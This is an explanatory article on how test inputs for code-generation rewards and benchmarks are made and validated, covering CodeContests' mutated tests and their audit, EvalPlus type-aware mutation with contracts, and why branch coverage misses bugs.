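# Generating Valid Test Inputs for Code Rewards: Typed Mutation, Grammars and Generator Programs Written by Language Models

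## How test inputs decide a code reward

Reinforcement learning on code trains language models to write programs. The model attempts a programming task many times, software scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. No person reads the programs; the software scores each one by running it on test inputs and comparing its outputs with answers that people believe are correct. Researchers grade models on benchmarks in the same way, but they don't use the results to update the model.

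Much of this work draws on competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs in timed contests on websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder. The problems have precise statements and many past solutions. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+* that the websites mostly keep their test data private. Anyone who wants to train on the problems therefore has to make new test data, for thousands of problems at a time. At that scale the data has to be generated automatically, and its quality limits the quality of the reward.

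### From program to reward

A *test input* is the data that a program runs on in one test. A *test case* is a test input paired with its expected output. The expected output usually comes from a *reference solution*, a program that people trust to be correct, often because it earned full marks on the contest site. *Differential testing* means running two programs on the same input and comparing their outputs. A code reward is mostly differential testing of the model's program against the reference solution.

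One round of training starts with a task, for which the model writes a group of programs, perhaps 8 or 16. A sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) runs every program on every test input in the suite. The model never sees these inputs. A program fails a test if its output is wrong, and also if it crashes or exceeds the limits on time and memory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the outcome of test *k* as *s*ₖ, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The pass rate over *K* tests is then

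*r* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_K) / *K*

and the conventional reward is all-or-nothing: *R* = 1 if *r* = 1, and *R* = 0 otherwise. Some trainers pay out the pass rate itself, which gives partial credit when no program in the group is fully right. The trouble is that a program that fails one test in a hundred is still a wrong program, and a brute-force shortcut can reach a higher pass rate than a sound program that needs one small repair.

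The training algorithm then compares the programs within the group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice, each program receives an *advantage*,

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. A positive advantage makes the program more probable next time, a negative one less. Suppose two programs out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two get +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each. Now suppose that one of the two is wrong, and passed because no test touched its bug. Its advantage is +1.73 all the same. Or suppose that both are correct and a bad test fails them: all eight rewards are zero, all eight advantages are zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. The algorithm has no other source of information about which programs were right.

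### Valid inputs, validators and checkers

The statement of a contest problem places conditions on the input, such as "*n* lies between 1 and 1,000" or "the graph is a tree". These conditions are the *precondition*, and an input that satisfies them is a *valid input*. A correct program only has to handle valid inputs. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, where the input is a set of items with arrows between some of them, and the program must print the items in an order that respects every arrow. No such order exists if the arrows form a cycle, so the problem statement guarantees that the graph has none. A program that loops forever on a cycle can therefore still be correct.

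People can write a precondition as code. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, add assertions such as `assert n > 0` to the function under test and call them *contracts*. Contest problems usually use a *validator*, a separate program that reads an input and checks whether it satisfies the precondition. A Codeforces guide by the user I_love_Hoang_Yen contains a short validator that reads an integer, checks that it is between 1 and 100 and is followed by a single space, and checks the rest of the file in the same way. If the integer is 0, the validator stops with a message that names the variable and the range. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem, which is sensible given that an invalid test was included in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university students. Ranges are easy to check, but checking whether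 a graph is connected or two polygons overlap takes an algorithm of its own. If the validator's author forgets a condition, the validator accepts inputs that violate only that condition.

A *checker* reads the input and the program's output and decides whether the output is acceptable. This matters when a problem has more than one correct answer. In a topological sort with *n* items and no arrows, for example, all *n*! orders are correct, so a character-by-character comparison with the reference's order would fail nearly every correct program. The checker may also have to allow for rounding in decimal numbers, or for "YES" where the reference printed "Yes". A missing checker and an invalid input both make correct programs fail, but they need different repairs.

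### Counting the errors

A test suite passes or fails each program, so the standard measures for binary classifiers apply to it, as *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) explains. Computing them requires a separate source for whether each program is correct, typically the contest site's official verdicts. Here are invented counts for 1,000 programs that a model might write for a set of tasks.

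| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong programs | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All programs | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects, here 760 of 800, or 95%. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, here 180 of 220, or 82%. Some authors call the TPR "recall", and some report the complements of the TPR and TNR, which are the false negative rate (10%) and the false positive rate (5%).

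Precision depends on the share of programs that are correct as well as on the suite, so it drops for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. If the TPR and TNR stay the same but the tasks are harder, so that only 20 of the 1,000 programs are correct, the suite accepts 18 correct programs and 49 wrong ones. Precision drops to 27%, and nearly three quarters of the rewards go to wrong programs.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how errors in the reward affect GRPO training. It defines *J* as the TPR minus the false positive rate, which is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 in both cases above, and derives that the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training moves towards correct programs if *J* is positive, away from them if it is negative, and in neither direction if it is zero.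 On this account, a moderately faulty suite slows learning without making the end result worse.

That result is less reassuring for real suites, because the model in its simple form assumes that every wrong program is equally likely to pass, while a real suite misses some kinds of bug more often than others. A suite without negative numbers, for example, passes every program whose only bug concerns negative numbers. A suite can therefore have an overall TNR of 95% and a TNR of zero for one kind of bug, and programs with that bug then receive the same reward as correct ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, likewise warn that total error rates do not characterise the learning signal by themselves, because errors shared by many tests or many programs affect it differently from independent errors.

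### When the inputs are too weak

A low TNR mostly means that no input in the suite triggers the bug. Suppose the task is to print the largest number in a list, and a program starts with a maximum of 0 and raises it whenever it finds a larger number. The program is correct on any list that contains a positive number, but on the list −5, −2 it prints 0 instead of −2. If the precondition allows negative numbers and the suite has no list made up only of them, the program still receives the reward.

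Slowness is harder to expose. He and colleagues describe the task of adding up the lengths of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, since their depth grows only with the logarithm of their size, so with 100,000 nodes the naive program needs something like a million steps and finishes at once. On a chain of the same size, where every node but the last has a single child, it needs about five billion. Another thousand random trees would not separate the naive program from an efficient one, because that takes a large, valid input with an unusual structure.

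### When the inputs break the precondition

Suppose a task requires a program to print the position of a target number in a sorted list, or −1 if the target is absent. One correct program scans the list from the left. Another uses binary search, which checks the middle element and discards the half that cannot contain the target. The two programs always give the same answer on sorted lists, but they can differ if the test suite includes an invalid input, such as the unsorted list 3, 1, 2 with target 3. The scan prints position 0. Binary search checks the 1 in the middle, discards everything to its left, and prints −1.

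Whichever program behaves differently from the reference fails. If the reference uses binary search, for example, the expected output is −1 and the scan gets no reward. The task defines no answer for an unsorted list, so the verdict shows only whether the program matches the reference where behaviour is arbitrary. In GRPO, programs that happen to match get a positive advantage and equally correct ones get a negative one, so the model learns to copy the reference's arbitrary behaviour. (Liu and colleagues call the failure of a correct program a false positive, as testers do for a false alarm. In the table's terms it is a false negative, and it lowers the TPR.) *Invalid-input pollution* is the presence of invalid inputs, such as this unsorted list, in a test suite.

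Wang and colleagues hold that invalid tests cause errors in both directions, rejecting correct programs and accepting wrong ones. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an extra test can never turn a rejection into a pass, so invalid tests most likely lead to wrong acceptances by taking the place of valid tests. If 30 of 100 tests are invalid, at most 70 check whether a program solves the task. On an invalid input where the reference prints nothing, a wrong program that also prints nothing matches it, and a pass-rate reward gives the program credit for the match.

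The all-or-nothing rule also means that a small fraction of invalid tests can deny many correct programs their reward. Suppose each test is invalid with probability *e*, and an invalid test fails a correct program with probability *f*. A correct program then passes one test with probability 1 − *ef*, and *n* tests with probability (1 − *ef*)ⁿ. If 1% of tests are invalid and each invalid test fails a correct program half the time, the probability of passing 100 tests is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so roughly four in ten correct programs lose their reward. At the same rates, the probability is 95% for 10 tests, 37% for 200, and below 1% for 1,000. Adding more inputs from the same source to strengthen a weak suite therefore makes this problem worse.

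The calculation assumes that tests are invalid independently of one another, and that a program passes or fails each invalid test independently of the others. Under these assumptions, about 37% of suites contain no invalid test. If every suite contained exactly one, the survival rate would be 50%.

Invalid inputs cluster in particular tasks. A method that makes only valid inputs when the precondition is a range of integers may make mostly invalid ones when it requires a tree or a permutation. If 99 of 100 tasks have 100 valid tests each and the last has 100 invalid ones, the overall share of invalid tests is still 1%, yet survival averages at least 99% and all the damage falls on one task. For that task the formula gives 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. This estimate is too low, because a program that matches the reference on one invalid input will probably match it on similar ones. An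 average over a whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks are still usable. For some sources, 1% is also unrealistically low. In CodeContests, a large public training set, Wang and colleagues' validators rejected about a third of the generated tests. The tasks that drop out tend to be those with structured inputs, so the loss is not random.

### Three ways to make inputs

Methods for making test inputs differ mainly in what someone must know about the task beforehand. *Mutation* alters an existing valid input, called the *seed input*. Its simplest form needs only seeds. *Type-aware mutation* also needs the data type of each part, so that a list of integers remains a list of integers, but neither form can ensure a condition like "no cycles". A *grammar*, a set of rewriting rules that produces all strings of a given format, builds inputs without a seed. Someone has to specify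 the format exactly, and conditions that relate distant parts of the input (the two ends of an edge must differ, for example) usually require extra constraints and a procedure that satisfies them. An *input generator* is a program that outputs test inputs, usually at random within stated limits. Its author must understand the whole precondition and should also know what mistakes people make on the task. A language model can often write such a program from the problem statement, and the program can produce inputs far larger than the model could write directly. For a tree, the generator might attach each new node to a randomly chosen earlier one, which always yields a valid tree. However, nearly all of these trees will be shallow, so the naive path-summing program would pass on them.

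## CodeContests: mutating existing inputs without knowing their structure

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote programs for contest problems. Its dataset, CodeContests, has 13,610 problems, 13,328 of them for training, and more than ten million contestant submissions, each labeled correct or incorrect. The dataset's weak point was its tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that Codeforces doesn't display the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters. Much of what the team could copy was therefore short. A training problem had about 15 hidden tests on average, plus two examples from the problem statement.

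The team made more tests by mutating the inputs they had. They flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered integers at random, and swapped or changed characters in strings. None of this requires knowing what the numbers mean. A 5 in an input may be a price, the end of an edge or the length of the list that follows, and mutation may turn it into a 6 in each case. The new price is probably harmless, but the new length announces six numbers where the file holds five. (Type-aware mutation, which Liu and colleagues applied to function arguments a year later, avoids that mismatch.)

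The team ran 30 correct solutions on each mutated input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. This is an *agreement filter*. The process ran on each problem until it had produced 200 tests or used ten hours of processor time. It added an average of 190 tests per problem to the validation set and 193 to the test set, but only 79 to the training set. According to the paper, 6.3% of problems fell short of 200 because of complex input formats. That figure fits the validation and test sets, but the training average of 79 is only possible if at least 60% of the training problems fell short.

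### What the new tests caught

To measure the improvement, Li, Choi and colleagues picked 50 problems that one of their models had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program for each. They did this once with the original tests and once with the enlarged suites. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

| | Original tests | With mutated tests |
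|---|---|---|
| Tests per problem | 12.4 | 203.7 |
| Accepted programs that were wrong | 62% | 4% |
| Accepted programs that were right but too slow | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted programs that were right and fast enough | 12% | 54% |

The 62% and 4% that the paper calls false positive rates are the shares of *accepted* programs that were wrong. In the terms used so far, precision rose from 38% to 96%, if slow programs count as correct. This is a large improvement, especially since the model had made a million attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to be accepted.

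Still, 4% of 50 is only two programs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The low rate also isn't due to mutation alone. In the validation and test sets, the team dropped every problem that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. The team didn't filter the training set this way and gave it less than half as many mutated tests, so a larger share of its accepted programs were probably wrong.

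Even with the mutated tests, 21 of the 50 accepted programs gave correct answers but used an algorithm too slow for the task's limits. Among the accepted programs that gave correct answers, the slow share fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48. Slow programs still passed because changing the values in an input hardly changes its size, and the seeds were mostly short. A 400-character input has room for at most 200 numbers, and even a program that compares every pair of them finishes in no noticeable time.

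Reading accepted programs also can't reveal correct programs that the tests reject. If a problem's tests rejected every program, the model never solved the problem, so it never entered the sample. The team knew of one way correct programs could fail. They estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems had multiple correct outputs, but they checked each program against only one, the output that most human solutions gave. They acknowledged that this could underestimate their model's performance, but they rejected the alternative of accepting any output that some human solution had printed, because it let many more wrong programs through.

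### The audit of 2025

Wang and colleagues examined whether the CodeContests tests were valid and how correct programs fared on them, then replaced the tests with outputs from generator programs, which validators had checked. They had a language model write a validator for each problem and ran these validators on 1.18 million CodeContests tests. Only 0.79 million (67.1%) passed.

The valid share may be lower for the mutated tests alone. Wang and colleagues describe the 1.18 million tests as generated, but that number equals the 11,690 problems they kept times the average of 101 tests per problem, so it may include tests copied from contest sites. About one in six tests in the training set is copied. If all the copied tests are valid, about 40% of the mutated tests are invalid. The validators can also be wrong, either accepting invalid tests or rejecting valid ones.

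The second part of the audit used programs whose verdicts were already known. For each problem, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions, and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each. They ran 1.72 million submissions. On more than 4,000 problems the TPR was at most 0.1 and the TNR at least 0.9.

A TNR of 0.9 doesn't show that a suite can tell correct programs from wrong ones if its TPR is 0.1. Such a suite accepts one in ten correct programs and one in ten wrong ones, the same rates expected from accepting a random tenth of programs without running them. A suite with a single test whose expected output no program can produce has a TNR of 100%, because it rejects every wrong program, but it also rejects every correct one.

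In training, *J* (the TPR minus the false positive rate) is zero for such a suite, so the reward favours neither correct programs nor wrong ones. *J* can't exceed 0.1 for any of the 4,000 problems. Often no program gets a reward, even when the model can solve the problem, and the model then learns nothing from it. If the model writes eight correct programs and each has a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time. With a 1% chance, all eight fail 92% of the time. Averages over the dataset hide this because each suite that rejects nearly everything raises the average TNR, so the TNR is only informative alongside the TPR of the same problem.

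### How thirty correct programs agree on an invalid input

The agreement filter did not remove all the invalid inputs, because a correct program doesn't have to check that its input meets the precondition. It still produces an output, and 30 programs that work in similar ways will often produce the same one.

Suppose a task lists courses, with arrows from each course to those that build on it, and asks for the number of arrows in the longest chain. The precondition is that the arrows form no cycle. A seed input has four courses and the arrows 3→1, 1→2 and 2→4, so the answer is 3. If a mutation lowers the first number by one, the arrows become 2→1, 1→2 and 2→4. Courses 1 and 2 then require each other, so the task defines no answer for this input.

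One common method repeatedly removes a course that no remaining arrow points to, and passes the chain length along its arrows. On the mutated input it removes course 3, stops because every remaining course has an arrow pointing to it, and prints 0. Another common method finds the longest chain from a course by first finding, recursively, the longest chain from each course that its arrows lead to. On the mutated input, the result for course 1 depends on the result for course 2, which depends on the result for course 1, so the program recurses until it runs out of memory and crashes. Both methods are correct on every valid input. If all 30 trusted solutions use removal, they all print 0, the input enters the suite with 0 as its expected output, and every recursive program fails the task.

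How often this happens depends on how rare the crashing method is. If a share *p* of correct programs behaves differently on some invalid input, and the 30 solutions are a random sample, the input passes the filter with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰. That is 74% for *p* = 1%, 21% for *p* = 5%, 4% for *p* = 10%, and about one in a billion for *p* = 50%. So the filter protects most correct programs from any single bad input, but not those that solve the task in an unusual way. It also doesn't limit the number of invalid inputs, because mutation continues until there are 200 tests or time runs out. If valid mutants are rare for a task, most of the inputs that pass the filter will be invalid.

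The filter also discards useful inputs. When a task allows several answers and correct solutions print different ones, it discards the input even if it is valid. If one of the 30 solutions has a rare bug that the contest site's tests missed, the filter discards any input that exposes the bug because the outputs disagree, though such an input would be worth having.

AlphaCode used test inputs without any such filter when it attempted a new problem. To choose which of its programs to submit, it ran them on new inputs from a second language model and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It had no correct solutions with which to filter the inputs, but Li, Choi and colleagues note that even invalid inputs help with grouping. At worst, an invalid input puts two equivalent programs in different groups. In a reward, it can cause a correct program to be marked wrong.

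### Other reasons why correct programs fail

Besides invalid inputs, Wang and colleagues attribute the 4,000 problems to CodeContests' lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. They estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems are of this kind, in line with the AlphaCode team's estimate. If the share is the same among the 10,166 problems in the audit, about 2,500 of them have several right answers. Missing checkers could then account for more than half of the 4,000, but at least 1,500 would need another explanation.

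Most of the problems caused by missing checkers probably come from the copied tests, because only the mutated tests had to pass the agreement filter. This filter removes inputs on which the solutions print different answers.

The runtime environment is a third possible cause. DeepMind warns in the dataset's README that the attached solutions may not compile or run exactly as they did on the original site. This can't be the main cause, since Wang and colleagues ran the same submissions on their replacement tests and found far fewer problems of this kind. But it may make invalid inputs more harmful. For example, a C++ program that reads past the end of a list prints whatever is in memory there, which can change with the compiler, so thirty programs might agree on DeepMind's machines but disagree elsewhere.

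Other measurements suggest that the damage is less widespread. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts by language models, ran the CodeContests suites on solutions that the dataset itself labels as correct. Of the 122 test-set problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one solution that failed. The paper attributes these failures to the same two causes, and gives the example of a mutated input of zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer. The share of affected problems, 29%, is lower than the audit's 39%, even though one failing solution was enough to count a problem here, while the audit required at least nine in ten to fail. The comparison is loose, since the test set comes entirely from Codeforces and the training set draws on several sites.

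*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average TPR of 85.18% and an average TNR of 81.52% for the original CodeContests tests. These figures are harder to reconcile with the audit. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 0.1, the average TPR can't exceed about 65%, even if every correct program passes on all the other problems.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of programs. Cai and colleagues kept only programs that ran successfully on the example inputs, and kept correct ones only if they also passed all the example tests. Without a checker, this second rule removes programs that print a different right answer to an example, and such programs would fail later tests for the same reason. Cai and colleagues also find that adding checkers raises the TPR on every dataset they compare, while lowering the TNR slightly. But neither selecting programs this way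 nor adding checkers makes an invalid test valid. If their average is representative, most of the invalid third does little harm to most correct programs, as one would expect after a filter with 30 solutions.

There is therefore stronger evidence that many tests are invalid than there is for how many problems they ruin. Wang and colleagues replaced the tests and added checkers at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement they measured came from each change. Running the same submissions on only the 0.79 million valid tests, still without checkers, would show how much of the damage came from the invalid ones.

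## EvalPlus: mutating function arguments by type

AlphaCode's mutations often broke inputs because a contest input is a text file, and nothing in the file distinguishes a price from the length of a list. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by requiring a function instead of a whole program. The test passes Python values directly to the function, so software can look up the type of every value. If a mutation adds an item to a Python list, the list's length updates automatically.

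The best-known benchmark of this kind is HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written tasks. Each task gives the model a function's name and arguments and a short description of what it should return. HumanEval has 9.6 tests per task on average, or 7.3 without the four tasks whose tests compare outputs on more than a hundred random inputs each. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus in 2023 to generate more tests, and released the enlarged benchmark as HumanEval+.

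### Where type-aware mutation comes from

Type-aware mutation began as a technique for fuzzing, which looks for bugs in software by running it on many generated inputs. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, applied it to SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Their tool, OpFuzz, takes a formula such as *a* × *b* > 1 and swaps one operator for another of a matching type. It replaces > only with operators that also compare numbers, such as = or ≤. Replacing > with + would produce a number where the formula needs a true or false value, and the solver would reject the formula before running any of the code worth testing. OpFuzz then runs two solvers on the new formula and checks whether their answers differ. In a year of testing, Winterer and colleagues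 reported 1,092 bugs with a tool of at most 212 lines. Developers confirmed 819 of them and had fixed 685 by the time of the paper.

A solver has to handle every well-typed formula, even one that divides by zero, so for OpFuzz every well-typed input is valid. HumanEval functions often have to handle only some values of the right type. For example, a function that returns the *n*th prime number has no answer for −3, even though −3 is an integer. EvalPlus therefore checks preconditions as well as types.

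### Seeds, rules and contracts

EvalPlus gets its seed inputs from ChatGPT. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs to show the format, and an instruction to produce inputs that test the function well. Three such prompts yield about 30 seeds per task. A language model is useful here because it can satisfy conditions that random changes would rarely meet, such as a requirement that a string be a palindrome. But using the model to write a thousand inputs for every task would be too slow and expensive, so Liu and colleagues generate the rest by mutation.

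The seeds form a pool. EvalPlus picks a random input from the pool, mutates it, and checks the result against the task's precondition. If the result is valid, it joins the pool, where EvalPlus may pick it again and mutate it further. The target is 1,000 new inputs per task within an hour. The mutation depends on the type of the value:

| Type | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Integer or decimal number | Add 1 or subtract 1 |
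| True or false | Choose one at random |
| None (Python's empty value) | No change |
| String | Remove part of it, repeat part of it, or replace part of it with a mutated version |
| List | Remove or repeat an item, replace an item with a mutated version, or insert a mutated copy of an item |
| Tuple or set | Treat it as a list, then convert it back |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, mutate an entry's value, or insert an entry with a mutated key and value |

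The rules for compound types mutate an item by calling the rule for that item's type. Suppose the argument is the list [[3, 1], [2]]. The list rule may replace the first item, which is itself a list, so the list rule runs again on [3, 1]. It may then replace the 3, which the number rule turns into a 4. The result is [[4, 1], [2]], which is still a list of lists of integers. An inserted item is always a mutated copy of an existing one, so these rules never put a string into a list of numbers.

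EvalPlus also collects fragments of earlier inputs and reuses them in later mutations. This helps when only some values of a type make sense. If a function sorts number words, as in "three one five", changing a letter produces a word like "thrve", which has no defined place in the order. Another number word from an earlier input is a safer replacement.

The final check is the contract, which Liu and colleagues wrote by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract checks only the input, so unlike AlphaCode's agreement filter, it can reject an invalid input on which every trusted solution gives the same output. For the other 81 tasks, which have no contract, EvalPlus treats any value of the right type as valid, so invalid inputs can enter the suite if a task has a condition that nobody wrote down.

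HumanEval+ averages 764.1 tests per task, including the original ones. The median is 982.5 and the minimum is 12, so a minority of tasks account for most of the shortfall from the target. Some functions may have few distinct valid inputs.

### How an extra 8 exposes a bug

HumanEval's task 58 is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program finds the common elements, sorts them, and then passes the sorted list through a set to remove duplicates. Python sets don't preserve order, but the program still passed all of HumanEval's tests.

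One of those tests uses the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4]. The program returns the common elements, 2, 3 and 4, in the right order because of how the standard version of Python stores sets. A small set has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and a non-negative integer goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by 8, if that slot is free. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore go into slots 2, 3 and 4. Converting the set back to a list reads the slots in order, so the numbers come out sorted.

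Now suppose a mutation adds 8 to the second list. The common elements, in the correct order, are 2, 3, 4, 8. But 8 leaves no remainder, so it goes into slot 0, and the program returns 8, 2, 3, 4. The same error occurs on the added input that Liu and colleagues show, where both lists are 6, 8, 1 and the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

Any common elements between 0 and 7 come out sorted, so a thousand more tests using only those numbers would have missed the bug. In the three original inputs that the paper prints, 8 appears in every first list but in no second list. The number rule alone would need at least four steps to add 8 to a second list of 3, 2 and 4, because the first step can insert only a number from 1 to 5. Fragment reuse can add it in one step, because 8 already appears in the first list.

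### The scores of 2023

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models on both versions of HumanEval. The table shows pass@1 for four of them, each generating one program per task without random sampling.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 |

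GPT-4's score dropped because 20 of the 145 programs that passed the original tests failed at least one added test. (The larger percentages in the paper's abstract, up to 28.9%, are relative reductions, not drops in points.) If the original tests had served as a reward, all 20 programs would have received it. Liu and colleagues didn't train any models, though, so their results concern only benchmark scores.

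Two open models, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that weak tests can produce a wrong ranking, but WizardCoder solved only two more tasks than ChatGPT, and Phind only six more. The paper also reports pass@1 estimated from 200 randomly sampled programs per task. By that measure the ranking is the same on both versions of the tests, with Phind ahead of ChatGPT (71.6 to 69.4 on the original tests) and WizardCoder behind. That comparison is also flawed, because it uses the best of four randomness settings for each open model but only one setting for ChatGPT. The evidence that the ranking changed is therefore weaker than the evidence that the original tests accepted too many programs.

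Part of the drop in score may come from correct programs that failed on invalid inputs or because of mistakes in the reference solution. HumanEval has no equivalent of a contest site's official verdicts, and Liu and colleagues report neither a TPR nor a TNR.

They did find many mistakes in HumanEval's own reference solutions. They wrote a new solution for every task, ran it against the original on the generated inputs, and found 18 faulty originals, 11% of the benchmark. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. In task 124, which checks whether a date is valid, the original contains this line:

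`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False`

In Python, "and" has higher precedence than "or", so the condition is true whenever the day is greater than 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects 31 December 1999. None of the original tests caught this bug. If Liu and colleagues had added the date as a test and kept the old reference solution, every correct program would have failed. Stronger inputs make it more important that the reference solution is correct, because they reach cases where it may be wrong.

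### What branch coverage misses

Running 764 tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also looked for much smaller suites that would reject nearly the same programs. They list requirements that the full suite meets and then look for a small subset that still meets all of them. Finding the smallest such subset is the set-cover problem, which is hard, so they use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the test that meets the most unmet requirements.

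Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of requirement for the smaller suite. The first is branch coverage, a common measure of test quality. A branch is a path a program can take at a decision, such as one outcome of an "if", and the smaller suite must run every branch that the full suite runs. The second uses seeded bugs. A tool makes many copies of the reference solution, each with one small error, such as < in place of ≤, and the smaller suite must catch every faulty copy that the full suite catches. (Testers call this mutation testing, but here the tool mutates the program, not the input.) The third uses wrong programs written by language models. For each model under evaluation, the suite must catch only the other models' wrong programs.

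Here are the results for GPT-4. The last column was calculated from the scores.

| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's pass@1 | Rejected, of the 20 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4 | 0 |
| Keeps branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0 | 4 |
| Catches the seeded bugs | 11.4 | 82.9 | 9 |
| Catches other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7 | 16 |
| Meets all three requirements | 16.1 | 78.0 | 17 |
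| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2 | 20 |

The reduced suites include the original tests, so matching the full suite's branch coverage took fewer than two extra tests per task. The original tests already ran almost every branch that HumanEval+ runs. A generator that stopped once it reached full coverage would have added almost no tests, and 16 of the 20 programs would still have passed. The coverage suite also misses most of the incorrect programs from other models, rejecting 3 of the 16 ChatGPT programs and 2 of the 8 StarCoder programs that the full suite rejects.

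Task 58 illustrates why. The faulty program finds the common elements, sorts them and converts them, which it can do without an "if". One input is then enough for complete coverage, even if the program's answer on that input is right. The bug depends on whether a number is greater than 7, and neither the faulty program nor a correct one needs a branch for that. Coverage also can't detect a case that the programmer forgot, because it has no branch to run. Many edge cases are of these two kinds, so branch coverage is a poor measure of whether a suite tests them. Low coverage is still informative, since tests can't find a bug in code they never run.

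The suite chosen using seeded bugs is stricter than the coverage suite for GPT-4, with almost the same number of tests, but its advantage is less consistent. The two suites give StarCoder the same score, and the coverage suite is slightly stricter for two of the CodeGen models. One reason may be that most seeded bugs are too easy to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that a tool that makes bugs by fixed rules succeeds only about 4.4% of the time on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP, another Python benchmark. To count as a success, a bug must get past the original tests. In most cases, bugs produced by language models succeeded more often.

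*CodeAssay* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports how many seeded bugs its tests catch instead of their coverage because, according to the paper, coverage correlates only weakly with how well a suite finds faults, while catching seeded bugs correlates with catching real ones. *Generator-Based Fuzzers with Type-Based Targeted Mutation* (Hussein, 2024) measures the benefit of type-based mutation in coverage and reports an average improvement of almost 20% over an existing fuzzer. Given the GPT-4 results, we can infer little from that figure about how many more bugs the fuzzer would find.

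The suite built from other models' wrong programs comes closest to the full one, but the comparison favours it. It has about two more tests per task than the coverage suite, and its selection criterion resembles the evaluation because language models often make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes also make the suite useful in practice, but building it requires a collection of wrong programs and a stronger suite to identify them, neither of which is available for a new task.

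### MBPP+ and the repairs

Liu and colleagues later extended MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks written by crowd workers, each with three tests. The extended version, MBPP+, covers only some of these tasks and adds an average of 104 tests to each, according to *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper evaluates its own models, trained with reinforcement learning, on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a common use of the two suites.

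The first version of MBPP+ had 399 tasks. In April 2024 the team removed 21 of them, mostly because the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong. According to the EvalPlus project page, pass@1 should rise by about four points on both the original and the enlarged tests. Removing the 21 tasks could explain a rise of that size by itself. A model that solved 279 of the 399 tasks, but none of the 21 removed, would go from 70% to 74% without solving anything new. The team also improved the expected outputs at the same time, which may explain part of the rise.

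HumanEval+ needed repairs too. The version history of EvalPlus lists fixes to contracts, inputs or reference solutions for 18 HumanEval tasks, some of which removed invalid inputs or corrected the conditions that had let them in. (The list also includes a task 166, which doesn't exist.) Four tasks needed fixes in two releases, and task 32 needed them in three. The history doesn't include the number of correct programs that the faulty versions rejected. But about one task in nine had some error, even though the functions were short and the researchers wrote the contracts specifically to exclude invalid inputs. A training set with thousands of more complicated tasks would probably contain many more such errors, and fewer people would check each task.

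### How newer models score

HumanEval+ is much easier for newer models than it was for GPT-4. In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 64 of its tasks, with four attempts per task. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next passed 232 of 256 attempts (91%) and gpt-oss-120b passed 225 (88%). Both models could probably score higher, because their reasoning was turned off or set low and answers in the wrong format counted as failures. But 64 tasks are a small sample. After checking the reference solutions, Usami and colleagues also cancelled another planned sample of tasks before generating any programs.

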